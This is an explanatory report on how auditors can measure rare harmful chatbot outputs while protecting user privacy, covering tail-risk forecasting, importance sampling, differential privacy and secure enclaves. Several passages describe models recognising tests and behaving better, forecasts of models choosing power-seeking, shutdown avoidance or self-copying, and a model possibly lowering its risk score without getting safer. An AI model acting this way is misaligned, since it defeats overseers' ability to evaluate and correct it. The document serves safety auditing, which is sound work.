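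Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a prompt they refuse once may get a harmful answer on another try. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to several small models without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

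Sampling more answers per prompt reveals more of the prompts that can produce unsafe answers, though it doesn't change the average rate of unsafe answers. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), going from 5 answers per prompt to 150 raised the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer from 771 to 1,554 for one model, while its rate of unsafe answers stayed at about 7.5%.

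### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this randomness to predict failures that hadn't yet appeared in testing. They measured each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a random answer to it shows the behavior. A prompt with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 will nearly always look safe, but it is much closer to failure than one with a probability of one in a billion. Their method has five steps:

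1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate, for each, the fraction S of all prompts that score higher.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to those ten points.
5. Set S = 1/n, solve for ψ and convert it back to a probability. The result is the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

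The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. The largest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns. In one of these, the Gumbel pattern, ln S falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this pattern here, but they don't prove it holds.

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 prompts. On the fitted line, the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, which is two-thirds of its earlier value. Because the line is straight on this scale, the exponent shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

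| Number of prompts | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

If the auditor had read one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts, the chance of seeing a harmful answer would have been about 0.02%. For one answer to each of 100,000 prompts, the same line implies a chance of about 10%. But the forecast is sensitive to the highest scores. If the worst prompt in 1,000 had a probability of 10⁻⁴·⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would drop from 1.7% to 0.3%.

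Jones and colleagues tested the Gumbel method on requests for help with ten chemical and nine biological dangers, with up to 100,000 prompts for each. In most tests they measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the key information, because they could compute it from the model's word probabilities without sampling any answers. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

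A smaller test was closer to what an auditor would do. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, though they left out substances for which the model already failed often.

They also forecast whether any system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model) would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. When no test prompt had pushed the probability above 50%, the forecasts missed the highest probability by 14 percentage points on average. But the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and it might act differently with real tools.

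The longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to ten billion would cover seven, and nobody has checked the extrapolation over that range.

### Measuring tiny probabilities

A harmful answer can take many forms, so the probability that a model produces one fixed sentence is only a rough substitute for the probability of harm. The auditor can estimate the probability of harm directly by sampling answers, but this takes millions of them if the probability is one in a million.

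*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two alternatives to plain sampling on small models. Importance sampling searches for inputs that trigger the rare output, then corrects for oversampling them. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal values and extends it to the rare output. Both methods outperformed plain sampling, and importance sampling was the better of the two.

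Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that the search often finds no trigger when the probability is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It then returns an estimate of zero, which an auditor could mistake for safety. Their method reaches the rare event through a series of more likely steps. For example, nine steps with a probability of one in ten each give a probability of one in a billion. An older extrapolation method tends to overestimate, which may suit an auditor who fears a missed danger more than a false alarm. All these tests used models with at most four layers and counted a single output word as the rare event.

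Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers from larger models. They altered a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled its answers, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered model. If the altered model gives a harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, that answer counts as one-thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires the model's weights, so an outside auditor would need the developer's cooperation.

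Their results also show that the chance of a harmful answer can depend heavily on wording. The model Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to one hateful request. For the worst of 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of that request, the chance was 19%.

### Prompts that nobody thought to test

A forecast can also fail because the test set lacks the kind of prompt that causes the worst failures. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) ran Jones and colleagues' method on WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

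They reproduced the problem in a game where users try to extract a password from a model. Optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, the line fitted to it describes only the weaker attacks. In an audit for nerve agent recipes, the missing prompt might be a jailbreak that users have found but the auditor hasn't.

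Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model until the forecast is accurate. In the password game, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. They warn that a model trained this way might lower its risk score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply. They looked for such leaks and found none, but an auditor should still keep some tests secret from the developer.

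### Borrowing real conversations

Another problem with artificial prompts is that models can often recognize them, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

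Williams and colleagues at OpenAI started from real ChatGPT conversations. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. For behaviors whose rates later changed by at least half, this method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Predicted rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for a behavior that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000. On average, the GPT-5.4 predictions were no better than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

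Using real conversations as prompts puts users' privacy at risk again. OpenAI did this work internally and published only totals. For an outside audit, a trusted party could generate the replies and release a noisy count of the harmful ones. At the same ε, this could detect more than a count of past incidents, because the trusted party could generate 100 replies to each conversation and count the conversations with at least one harmful reply, without adding more noise.

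Suppose each of a million conversations has a one in a million chance of leading to a harmful reply. The log would contain about one incident, but generating about 100 new replies to each conversation would raise the count to about 100, well above the 46 needed at ε = 0.1. False flags would also become about 100 times as common. The method wouldn't help if only a handful of conversations could ever trigger the behavior.

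Tests on public conversations use none of the privacy budget. Williams and colleagues repeated their test with WildChat, whose users agreed to publication, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 such conversations. That is enough to measure common failures, but a behavior that occurs once in ten million conversations would have a 1% chance of appearing.

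### Answers that reveal training data

Language models sometimes repeat parts of their training data, which may include private documents or users' conversations. An auditor's prompts could therefore reveal information about people in that data, even if the auditor never uses the log. If the developer trained the model with differential privacy, this risk stays within a fixed limit no matter how many prompts the auditor sends.

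Let M be the private training procedure and D the training data, so that M(D) is the finished model. The auditor sends any number of prompts to this model and ends up with a transcript, f(M(D)). For any set T of possible transcripts, let R be the set of models that would produce one of them, with the random choices in the answers fixed in advance. Then

Pr[f(M(D)) ∈ T] = Pr[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ R] + δ

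The last probability equals Pr[f(M(D′)) ∈ T], so the transcript has the same privacy guarantee as the model. This rule is called post-processing. The noise doesn't weaken the audit, because the developer added it during training and the auditor is testing the finished model, including any dangerous behaviors it learned.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter Google model, at its release the largest openly available language model trained from the start with differential privacy. During training, the software limits how much each example can change the model and adds noise to each update. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). The team prompted the model with the beginnings of about a million training passages and found no memorized text, while every comparable Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorized some.

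The guarantee is weaker for repeated documents. The training mix could include the same document up to seven times, which would raise that document's ε to 14. Privacy also made the model less capable. VaultGemma scored 11% on a trivia test where a similar-sized model without differential privacy scored 40%. The team compares its overall usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. A company that wants a leading chatbot is unlikely to accept that loss just to make audits easier.

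### Rationed answers

Private prediction, the alternative, trains the model normally and adds noise to each answer, so every answer uses some of the privacy budget. With a total budget of ε = 10 and 0.01 per query, basic composition allows 1,000 queries. If all the answers are clean, the auditor can rule out only rates above about 0.3%. With δ = 10⁻⁹, the advanced composition formula in *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (2020) allows about 19,600 queries, which lowers that threshold to 0.015%.

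Even these numbers are optimistic for a chatbot because, as Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) point out in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, a written passage consists of hundreds of separate predictions, one for each token. If each token uses a privacy budget of 0.01, basic composition allows five answers of 200 tokens. If all five are clean, the auditor can rule out only rates of dangerous behavior above 45%.

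Users' questions would have to draw on the same budget, because the answers to them reveal training data too. A service with ten million conversations a day would use up a budget of 1,000 queries in about nine seconds, even at one query per conversation. The developer could add noise only to the auditor's answers, but then the auditor would be testing a different system from the one users have.

To add the noise, the developer usually splits the training data into separate parts and trains one model on each. The models vote on the next word, as in a method described in *Submix* (2022), and the system adds noise to the votes before it selects the winning word. Because the parts are separate, one training record can affect only one model's vote.

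Voting also suppresses rare answers. Suppose 1,000 models vote on whether to comply with a dangerous request, and 30 of them would comply. A model picked at random would comply 3% of the time. If the system picks each option with probability proportional to e^(0.005 × votes) (ε = 0.01), it complies only 0.9% of the time. With 10,000 models and the same 3% in favor, it practically never complies. This makes users safer if they get their answers from the same vote, but if they talk to a single model, they face a danger that the vote hides from the auditor.

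Too few models cause the opposite problem. With 100 models and the same ε, a vote of 3 to 97 would lead to compliance 38% of the time. Most of those dangerous answers would come from the noise.

Several refinements save privacy budget but make auditing harder. Some systems return no answer when the vote is close, and *A Fairness Analysis on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles* (2021) notes that this can exclude inputs on which the models disagree. An auditor would especially want to see those inputs. Other systems, including the one in *Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (2026), use the sparse vector technique to spend budget only on hard questions. This works well for everyday use, but an audit full of borderline requests would soon exhaust the budget.

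*Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024) describes PMixED, a system that divides a fixed privacy budget equally among all queries and moves each answer closer to a public model's. In Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani's tests, PMixED kept at most 3% of the benefit of the private training data after a million tokens, so by then an auditor would be testing little more than the public model.

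Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani's own system kept 98% of the benefit over the same million tokens, because it adds noise only where the models disagree. At the strictest setting, however, the noise changed 52% of the votes in those cases, so rare answers would still be unreliable. The system also relies on a different guarantee, PAC privacy, which applies when the training data is chosen at random and limits what an attacker can learn on average, not in the worst case.

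Private training is the better choice for an audit that needs many answers. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) cites experiments in which private training often gave more accurate predictions than adding noise to each answer when the number of queries was large.

### Harms that need real users, long histories or tools

Most of these methods test one reply at a time. Angell and colleagues studied only single questions, and two-thirds of the WildChat conversations that Sheahan and Carroll sampled had at most two user messages. A chatbot that gradually confirms someone's delusions over several months might pass every such test. An auditor could have another model play the user, but would then need evidence that the simulated user behaves like a vulnerable person.

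Tools are also hard to imitate. In Sheahan and Carroll's study, prediction errors were about 37 times larger for the failures most closely tied to tool use and long tasks. Williams and colleagues had a model invent the responses of tools such as code repositories and web services. They then asked a second model to pick the real run from a pair, and it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, almost what guessing would produce, once the simulator had the original conversation, the matching code, records of past tool responses and read-only access to live services. An outside auditor would have to get all of these from the developer.

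An auditor's own prompts also can't show how other people have used the model. If an auditor discovers a jailbreak that produces a nerve agent recipe, the developer can fix it, but someone has to search the log to find out whether anyone has already used it.

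## Protecting ordinary users while searching for the few

Ordinary differential privacy hinders the search for a few dangerous users because it protects someone who extracted a nerve agent recipe as much as it protects everyone else. *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2016) proposed a guarantee that covers only part of a population. Its motivating examples were intelligence agencies looking for terrorists and health agencies looking for infected people. The proposed search limits what anyone can learn about protected people but can name targeted people outright.

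### How the search works

In one model, an agency holds a network of contacts between people, such as phone calls, and each person's contacts are the private data. The agency doesn't know who is a target. It can find out whether someone is a target by investigating them, for instance by tapping their phone or testing a blood sample, but it doesn't have the resources to investigate everybody.

An agency can search for targets by investigating a known target's contacts, then the contacts of any new targets. This can expose innocent people even if the agency publishes only the targets' names. Suppose health officials find one patient and then a second, whose only connection to the first is you. As Pacific Standard's *Searching Private Data, and Ensuring It Stays Private* explains, people might infer that you are the link and have the disease.

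Kearns and colleagues add noise at the point where this can happen:

1. The agency investigates all the contacts of a known target, then the contacts of every new target, until it runs out. This step has no noise.
2. It gives everyone it hasn't investigated a score for closeness to the known targets, such as the number of contacts they share, and adds Laplace noise to each score.
3. It investigates people in order of their noisy scores until it finds another target, then returns to step 1.

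The output is a list of confirmed targets. The first step finds a whole group of targets who are in contact with one another. It would find the same group whatever contacts the protected people had, so it reveals nothing about them. The second step depends on protected people, because one of them might be the shared contact that raises the second patient's score. The noise hides whether any particular protected person is that contact.

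### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee has the same form as ordinary differential privacy but defines neighboring datasets more narrowly. Two networks are neighbors only if they have the same targets and differ in the contacts of one protected person. The probability of any list of names can differ by at most a factor of e^ε between neighbors. Finding the first group uses none of the privacy budget and finding each later group uses ε, so finding k groups uses (k − 1)ε. The total doesn't depend on how many people the agency investigates or names.

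Ordinary differential privacy would forbid such a list, just as it forbids releasing a single transcript, because one person's data would decide whether a name appears. Under the narrower definition, replacing a target with an innocent person doesn't produce a neighboring network, so the inequality doesn't apply.

The guarantee covers only the published list. An agency that investigated the entire population would satisfy it with ε = 0, since it wouldn't need to look at anyone's contacts. Kearns and colleagues treat investigations as a separate harm, called intrusion. More noise reveals less about protected people but leads the agency to investigate more of them. The model also assumes that investigations are secret. If officials interviewed your friends, the interviews alone would reveal that you had a high score.

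### Tests on researchers and actors

Kearns and colleagues tested the search on two public networks. One links 956,043 researchers in the publication database DBLP who have coauthored papers, and the other links 235,710 actors in the film database IMDb who have appeared in the same films. Neither network has real targets, so the team created some by simulating an infection that spread at random from one person to their contacts over several rounds. They then made some of the infected people immune, which broke the rest into separate groups.

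On the film network, Kearns and colleagues compared 200 runs of the private search with a search that added no noise. When one group was much larger than the others, the private search found almost as many targets for the same number of investigations. It fell further behind when the groups were closer in size, because it had to look for new groups more often. When all the groups were small, both searches found few targets, and the private one found slightly fewer. Kearns and colleagues show these results as graphs, without totals, and report similar results for the publication network.

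They report privacy as the factor e^ε, which averaged about 1.17 when one group dominated (ε ≈ 0.16) and stayed below 2 in every setting. The proof in their supplement supports weaker figures. With noise of scale 20, they counted 0.05 toward ε for each new group, but the proof requires 0.1 for the same ranking. This doubles ε, so 1.17 becomes about 1.37 and the limit of 2 becomes 4, which is still a fairly strong guarantee.

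The simulation also made the search easier by placing the groups of targets close together in the network. Real targets may have fewer contacts in common.

### Applying the idea to a log

Kearns and colleagues didn't study AI logs, but an auditor could adapt their idea to them. Software would score each conversation by how likely it is to be an incident, and a trusted party would add noise to the scores. A reviewer would read conversations in order of noisy score, and the auditor would receive only the confirmed incidents.

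The noise is unnecessary when each score depends only on the conversation's own text and the reviewer reads everything above a fixed score. Adding an innocent conversation to the log then can't change the report, so innocent conversations have ε = 0. In a log of ten million conversations with one incident, a flagger that catches every incident and flags one harmless conversation in 10,000 would give the reviewer about 1,001 conversations to read. The auditor would learn of the incident with certainty, whereas ordinary differential privacy at ε = 0.1 limits the power to 5.5%.

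If 1,001 conversations are too many to read, the reviewer can't just read the 500 with the highest scores, because one more innocent conversation with a high score could push the incident out of the top 500. The report would then depend on that innocent conversation. Kearns and colleagues handle this by adding noise to the stopping point. A simpler solution is to flip a coin for each flagged conversation and read it only if the coin lands heads. This keeps ε at 0 but misses half of the incidents on average.

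Noise is necessary when a score depends on other people's conversations. Suppose a jailbreak spreads online and thousands of curious people paste it into the chatbot. The number of conversations containing the same text is a useful warning sign, but each curious user raises the score of everyone else who pasted it. The table shows how many innocent conversations the reviewer would read, on average, before reaching a single incident in a log of ten million, assuming the innocent conversations all have the same score.

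| Incident's lead over the innocent conversations | Read first at ε = 0.1 (noise scale 20) | Read first at ε = 1 (noise scale 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.8 million | 1,400 |
| 100 | 118,000 | fewer than 1 |
| 200 | 1,400 | fewer than 1 |
| 300 | 13 | fewer than 1 |

If the flagger first cut the log to about 1,000 conversations, all these numbers would be 10,000 times smaller. An auditor should therefore filter conversations by their own text before using any score that needs noise.

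Each further search would use another 0.1 of the budget in the middle column. But once the reviewer confirms an incident, reading the rest of that account's conversations uses no more of the budget, for the same reason that the first step of the network search uses none. If ten accounts had a thousand incidents each, ten searches could find all 10,000 with a total ε of 1.

### Where the analogy breaks down

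The reviewer in this example reads a thousand innocent conversations to find one incident. Many of the users would consider this a loss of privacy, even though it isn't one under the formal privacy guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't prevent the reviewer from disclosing what they read, so the audit would need other safeguards, such as a secure review room.

Reviewers make mistakes, but Kearns and colleagues assume that investigations never do. Suppose a log has 46 incidents and 4,600 false flags. If the reviewer wrongly confirms 1% of the false flags, the report will contain 46 innocent conversations, as many as there are real incidents. A novelist who asked how nerve agents work could be among the people exposed, and would have no protection.

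A deeper problem is the model's assumption that being a target is separate from the private data. A person's contacts could change completely without affecting whether that person is protected. In a log, however, the content of the private conversation determines whether it is an incident. Kearns and colleagues leave open whether a rigorous guarantee is possible when target status depends on the private data.

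The answer depends on the rule for what counts as an incident. If the rule is applied to each conversation separately, the definition still works, because adding an innocent conversation doesn't change the status of any other. Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya (2019), in *How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies*, agree that fixing the protected records in advance works in such cases. But users can't know beforehand whether they'll be protected, because that depends on what they type and how the chatbot replies.

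The definition fails when the rule compares conversations with one another. Detecting the spam operation that Anthropic's staff caught would require such a rule. Suppose a rule counts the same request from 50 accounts as coordinated abuse. If 49 accounts make the request, the auditor receives nothing, but if one more person happens to make it, all 50 conversations appear in the report. The logs with and without that person have different targets, so the guarantee doesn't limit what the report reveals about that person.

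### Other ways to relax the guarantee

Several other definitions also protect some records less than others. Doudalis, Kotsoginannis and colleagues (2017), in *One-sided Differential Privacy*, start with a policy that labels each record as sensitive or not. Releasing every record that isn't sensitive would be a mistake, because a gap can be revealing. If a building's tracking system hides people only when they are in the smokers' lounge, anyone who disappears from it must be there. Doudalis and colleagues call this an exclusion attack. They prevent it by releasing each non-sensitive record with probability

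1 − e^(−ε)

The system releases each ordinary record with probability 1 − e^(−ε), which is about 63% at ε = 1 and 9.5% at ε = 0.1. A missing record could therefore be a sensitive one or an ordinary one that the system withheld at random.

If incidents were the non-sensitive records, an auditor at ε = 0.1 would need 30 of them for a 95% chance of receiving at least one, compared with 46 to detect them from a noisy count. The auditor would also receive the transcript and have no false alarms, provided the labels were right. But withholding incidents does little to protect ordinary users here. Even if the auditor received every incident, a conversation's absence from the list would show only that the chatbot did nothing dangerous in it, and few people would mind others knowing that.

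The definition allows a one-sided method to give an answer that proves a sensitive record is absent from the data, with probability up to 1 − e^(−ε). Asif and colleagues object that such a method can reveal whether the record is in the data. Their example goes too far, because the definition doesn't allow a method to reveal this every time.

A different approach reduces how much the reviewer has to read. *Using Noisy Binary Search for Differentially Private Anomaly Detection* (Bittner, Sarwate and Wright, 2018) describes a method that protects every record except a single anomaly. It repeatedly splits the data into two groups and compares noisy versions of the highest suspicion score in each. This gradually narrows down where the anomaly probably is, and can produce a short list for investigation. Narrowing ten million conversations down to one would take 24 splits even if the search chose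 the correct group every time, for a total ε of 2.4 at 0.1 per split. The method also assumes exactly one anomaly, while an auditor may not know whether there are any.

Asif and colleagues designed their own definition, sensitive privacy, for rules that compare records. A record counts as an anomaly if the data contain no more than a set number of similar records. Normal records have full protection, as does any record that would become normal if up to k records were added or removed. The more unusual a remaining record is, the less protection it has.

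Sensitive privacy can give much more accurate answers than ordinary differential privacy. When one record can change the answer to a yes/no question, an ordinary differentially private method with ε = 0.1 must give the wrong answer at least 47.5% of the time on one of the two datasets that differ by that record. In a test on 284,807 credit card transactions, the best ordinary method had that error rate, while the error rate under sensitive privacy was practically zero. Under sensitive privacy, the error rate was 8.7% on 3,772 thyroid records, where a record needed far fewer similar ones to count as normal.

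Asif and colleagues say they have solved the problem that Kearns and colleagues left open, but their solution is for unusual records, and a dangerous conversation may not be unusual. A request for a nerve agent recipe disguised as chemistry homework could resemble thousands of real homework questions and keep full privacy protection, while someone who wrote in a rare language about a rare illness could lose most of theirs. The method also checks one specified record at a time, so the auditor would still need another way to choose which conversations to check.

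### Who decides who loses protection

All these definitions need someone to decide whose privacy matters less. Motherboard's *Algorithms claim to hunt terrorists while protecting the privacy of others* called the division into protected and unprotected people "ominous". The definitions don't test whether the division is a good one. If a government put critics of its leader on the target list, the guarantee to everyone else would still hold. *Identifying Anomalies while Preserving Privacy* (Asif, Vaidya and Papakonstantinou, 2021) notes that in the extreme case where the rule counts nothing as normal, a method that always gives the exact answer satisfies sensitive privacy.

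Kearns and colleagues reply that agencies already search this kind of data, often with no formal protection for anyone. In Penn Today's *Balancing privacy and security network analysis*, Roth says the team wanted to minimize intrusion without letting terrorists escape. Protecting everyone equally also has a drawback, because searching for a single incident then weakens every user's guarantee. To find one with 95% power and a 5% false alarm rate, a noisy count needs ε ≈ 4.6, which allows one conversation to change the probability of an answer by a factor of 100.

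This is a good argument for a short, public list of extreme harms that the parties settle on before the audit, but it is much weaker for harms to the user. If a chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide, that conversation is an incident, and the victim would lose protection.

Auditors can avoid part of this problem because they are looking for model failures, not guilty users. They could receive the exact number of confirmed incidents and the dangerous parts of the chatbot's replies, without account names or users' messages. Innocent conversations would keep the same privacy guarantee, and the audit would reveal much less about the people in the incidents. A reply can still repeat what the user wrote, so someone would have to check each excerpt before releasing it.

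## Letting auditors examine raw records in a secure environment

An audit can also leave the log unaltered and control who works with it and what they take away. In a supervised facility, vetted people read conversations on computers that can't send anything out. In a secure enclave, which is a chip that keeps its working memory encrypted, nobody reads the conversations, and the chip runs only code that the auditor and the developer have both approved. The steps are much the same in both cases:

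1. The developer loads the log into the secure environment.
2. The auditor proposes a question, and the developer or a regulator checks that it doesn't single out a user.
3. The reviewers or the code work on the complete records, without noise.
4. Someone checks the results before they leave, and adds noise to any figures meant for publication.

Anthropic's pilot also kept Claude conversations on the company's own servers, but there the suppression threshold applied to everything the researchers received.

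In the earlier example, a log of ten million conversations contains one incident, and about 1,001 conversations are flagged. At two minutes each, reviewers can read all the flagged conversations in about 33 hours. They will find the incident if they recognize it, while a noisy count at ε = 0.1 would almost always miss it.

An exact count of flags isn't enough to detect a rare incident. If the code in an enclave reported only the number of flags, the auditor would see 1,001, but a log with no incidents would produce about 1,000, give or take 32. Someone has to read the flagged conversations, or a much more accurate model has to check them inside the enclave.

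Questions that auditors ask inside the secure environment use none of the privacy budget for published results. An auditor could ask a thousand questions, follow up on the answers, and publish five figures at ε = 0.2 each, for a total ε of 1. But the auditor has to choose which five figures to publish before seeing the data. If the report includes a count for nerve agents only because a reviewer found an incident, including the count reveals the incident, no matter how much noise the count contains.

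### What an announcement reveals

The auditor might want to publish only the sentence "We found at least one incident." It names nobody, but it isn't differentially private, because if only one conversation in the log contains an incident, removing that conversation would make the sentence false.

How much this reveals about a person depends on who else could have been responsible. Suppose a police officer thinks there is a probability p that a certain chemist extracted a nerve agent recipe, and a probability q that somebody else in the log did. If the auditors find every incident, the announcement raises the officer's suspicion of the chemist from p to

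p / (p + (1 − p) · q)

With p = 1%, this gives:

| Chance that somebody else caused an incident | Suspicion of the chemist after the announcement |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

The announcement may reveal very little about the chemist if the chatbot has a hundred million users, but it could amount to an accusation if one company provides the chatbot to 200 employees. If the chemist had only one conversation in the log, an announcement based on a noisy count at ε = 1 could raise the suspicion to at most 2.7% in every row. But at a 5% false alarm rate, a single incident would trigger that announcement only 13.6% of the time.

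The regulator's public actions can reveal the same thing. If it fines developers only after confirmed incidents, a fine reveals as much as the written sentence. The regulator could instead report once a year on several developers together, which would make it harder to tell who was responsible. The public would learn about the danger later, but the regulator could still privately order a fix on the first day.

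### How an enclave proves what it is running

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how two organizations that don't trust each other can share an enclave. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to create a signing key. As each layer of software loads, the enclave computes a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters that layer. The chip signs the full set of fingerprints. Each organization compares them with the fingerprints of the software it agreed to, and sends its data only if they all match.

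The software also has to be safe, because an enclave with remote login switched on could pass the check and then let an administrator in. Trask and colleagues therefore want outsiders to be able to rebuild nearly all of the software from public source code and get identical fingerprints. The chip maker keeps the lowest layers secret, so everyone has to trust it for those. The protection also fails if the chip maker and the cloud provider work together, or if the chip's secret numbers leak.

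An enclave could hide the auditor's questions from the developer, so the developer would have a harder time preparing for them. But the developer would have to approve code it couldn't read. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, while software checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out.

That rule suits tests of a model better than searches of a log, because hidden code could put a user's secret into the result, for instance by returning a "count" whose digits are a phone number. A log audit would have to limit the result to something like a yes or no, or add noise to it.

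### OpenMined's pilots

The nonprofit OpenMined has tried several versions of this design with its software PySyft, which lets outsiders run approved code on data they can't see. Its first large pilot came out of the Christchurch Call, a group of governments and technology companies formed after a terrorist livestreamed his 2019 attack on two mosques in New Zealand. In the pilot, which ended in November 2023, four outside researchers sent questions to LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion about what their recommendation algorithms showed people.

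According to OpenDP, an open-source differential privacy project, LinkedIn's data had about 70 million rows, each recording the top post in one user's feed during one session. LinkedIn required differential privacy for every query, and its data managers set the budgets. The pilot is therefore a rare example of an AI audit under a privacy budget, although it examined a recommendation algorithm, not a chatbot. *OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website, describes differential privacy protection for all results from both companies.

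*Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) reports that technology, finance and legal posts had two to three times the share of LinkedIn's feed data that those industries have of US employment. The paper calls this algorithmic bias, but the comparison can't separate the algorithm's choices from the fact that some professions may post more. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that the top 10% of Dailymotion videos received 75% of recommendations. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes another analysis, which found that Dailymotion's algorithm didn't favor sexually suggestive videos.

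These questions were all about common things, so noise hardly affects the answers. An industry with 1% of LinkedIn's data would have 700,000 rows, and at ε = 0.1 the noise would typically change that count by ten.

Wagh and colleagues wrote their code on mock data before running it on the real data. They say they couldn't have managed without the mock data, but it was also misleading. It followed a bell curve with few outliers, while the real data had long tails and many outliers, so the team needed extra queries to learn what the real data looked like. This would be a bigger problem for an auditor looking for rare harms, because mock data made this way would leave out the cases that matter most.

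In 2024 OpenMined tested an enclave with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. The test used public stand-ins for each side's secrets, the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time writing and approving the code.

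The first test with real secrets followed in 2026. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August that outsiders had evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights, and without Google seeing their prompts. The evaluators were AVERI, an AI auditing nonprofit, which used prompts from the industry group MLCommons that no model had processed before, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which used its own prompts about harmful content. The model ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip. This kind of encryption slows such chips by less than 5%.

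Trask and colleagues acknowledge some large gaps. Removing Google's proprietary code from the model's software would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI agreed to a setup that outsiders couldn't fully inspect. Google's own services also signed and verified the enclave's report. Proponents of enclaves usually assume that the cloud provider has little reason to help one side cheat, but here Google was both the cloud provider and the developer under test.

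The published accounts of the two enclave tests don't mention differential privacy. Neither test needed it, because neither involved users' conversations. An enclave that searched a chatbot's log would also have to protect the users, a third group who wouldn't be there to check the fingerprints or approve the code.

### A legal right to raw data in Europe

All of OpenMined's pilots depended on companies agreeing to take part. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act instead lets vetted researchers demand non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines, in order to study risks to European society. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out how this works.

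The data can include what individual users saw and how they reacted. A national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, decides how to protect it. The regulator can allow the company to send the data to the researchers, or require a secure environment that the data never leaves. The environment's operator has to give each researcher a separate login, restrict them to the approved data, log who accessed what, and provide enough computing power for the project. The regulator also considers measures such as non-disclosure agreements and security training. The regulation's rules on access don't require adding noise.

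A company can ask the regulator to change a request, for instance because it would expose trade secrets. The Commission says commercial interests aren't an automatic reason to refuse, but they can justify stricter security. This is a better starting point for an auditor than PySyft's usual arrangement, which Beers and Toner point out lets the company reject any question.

The process is also slow. The regulator has 80 working days to decide whether to send the company a request, and if the company disputes the decision, mediation can take another 65. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025), by researchers who took part in an 18-month pilot program, says that significant barriers remain in practice.

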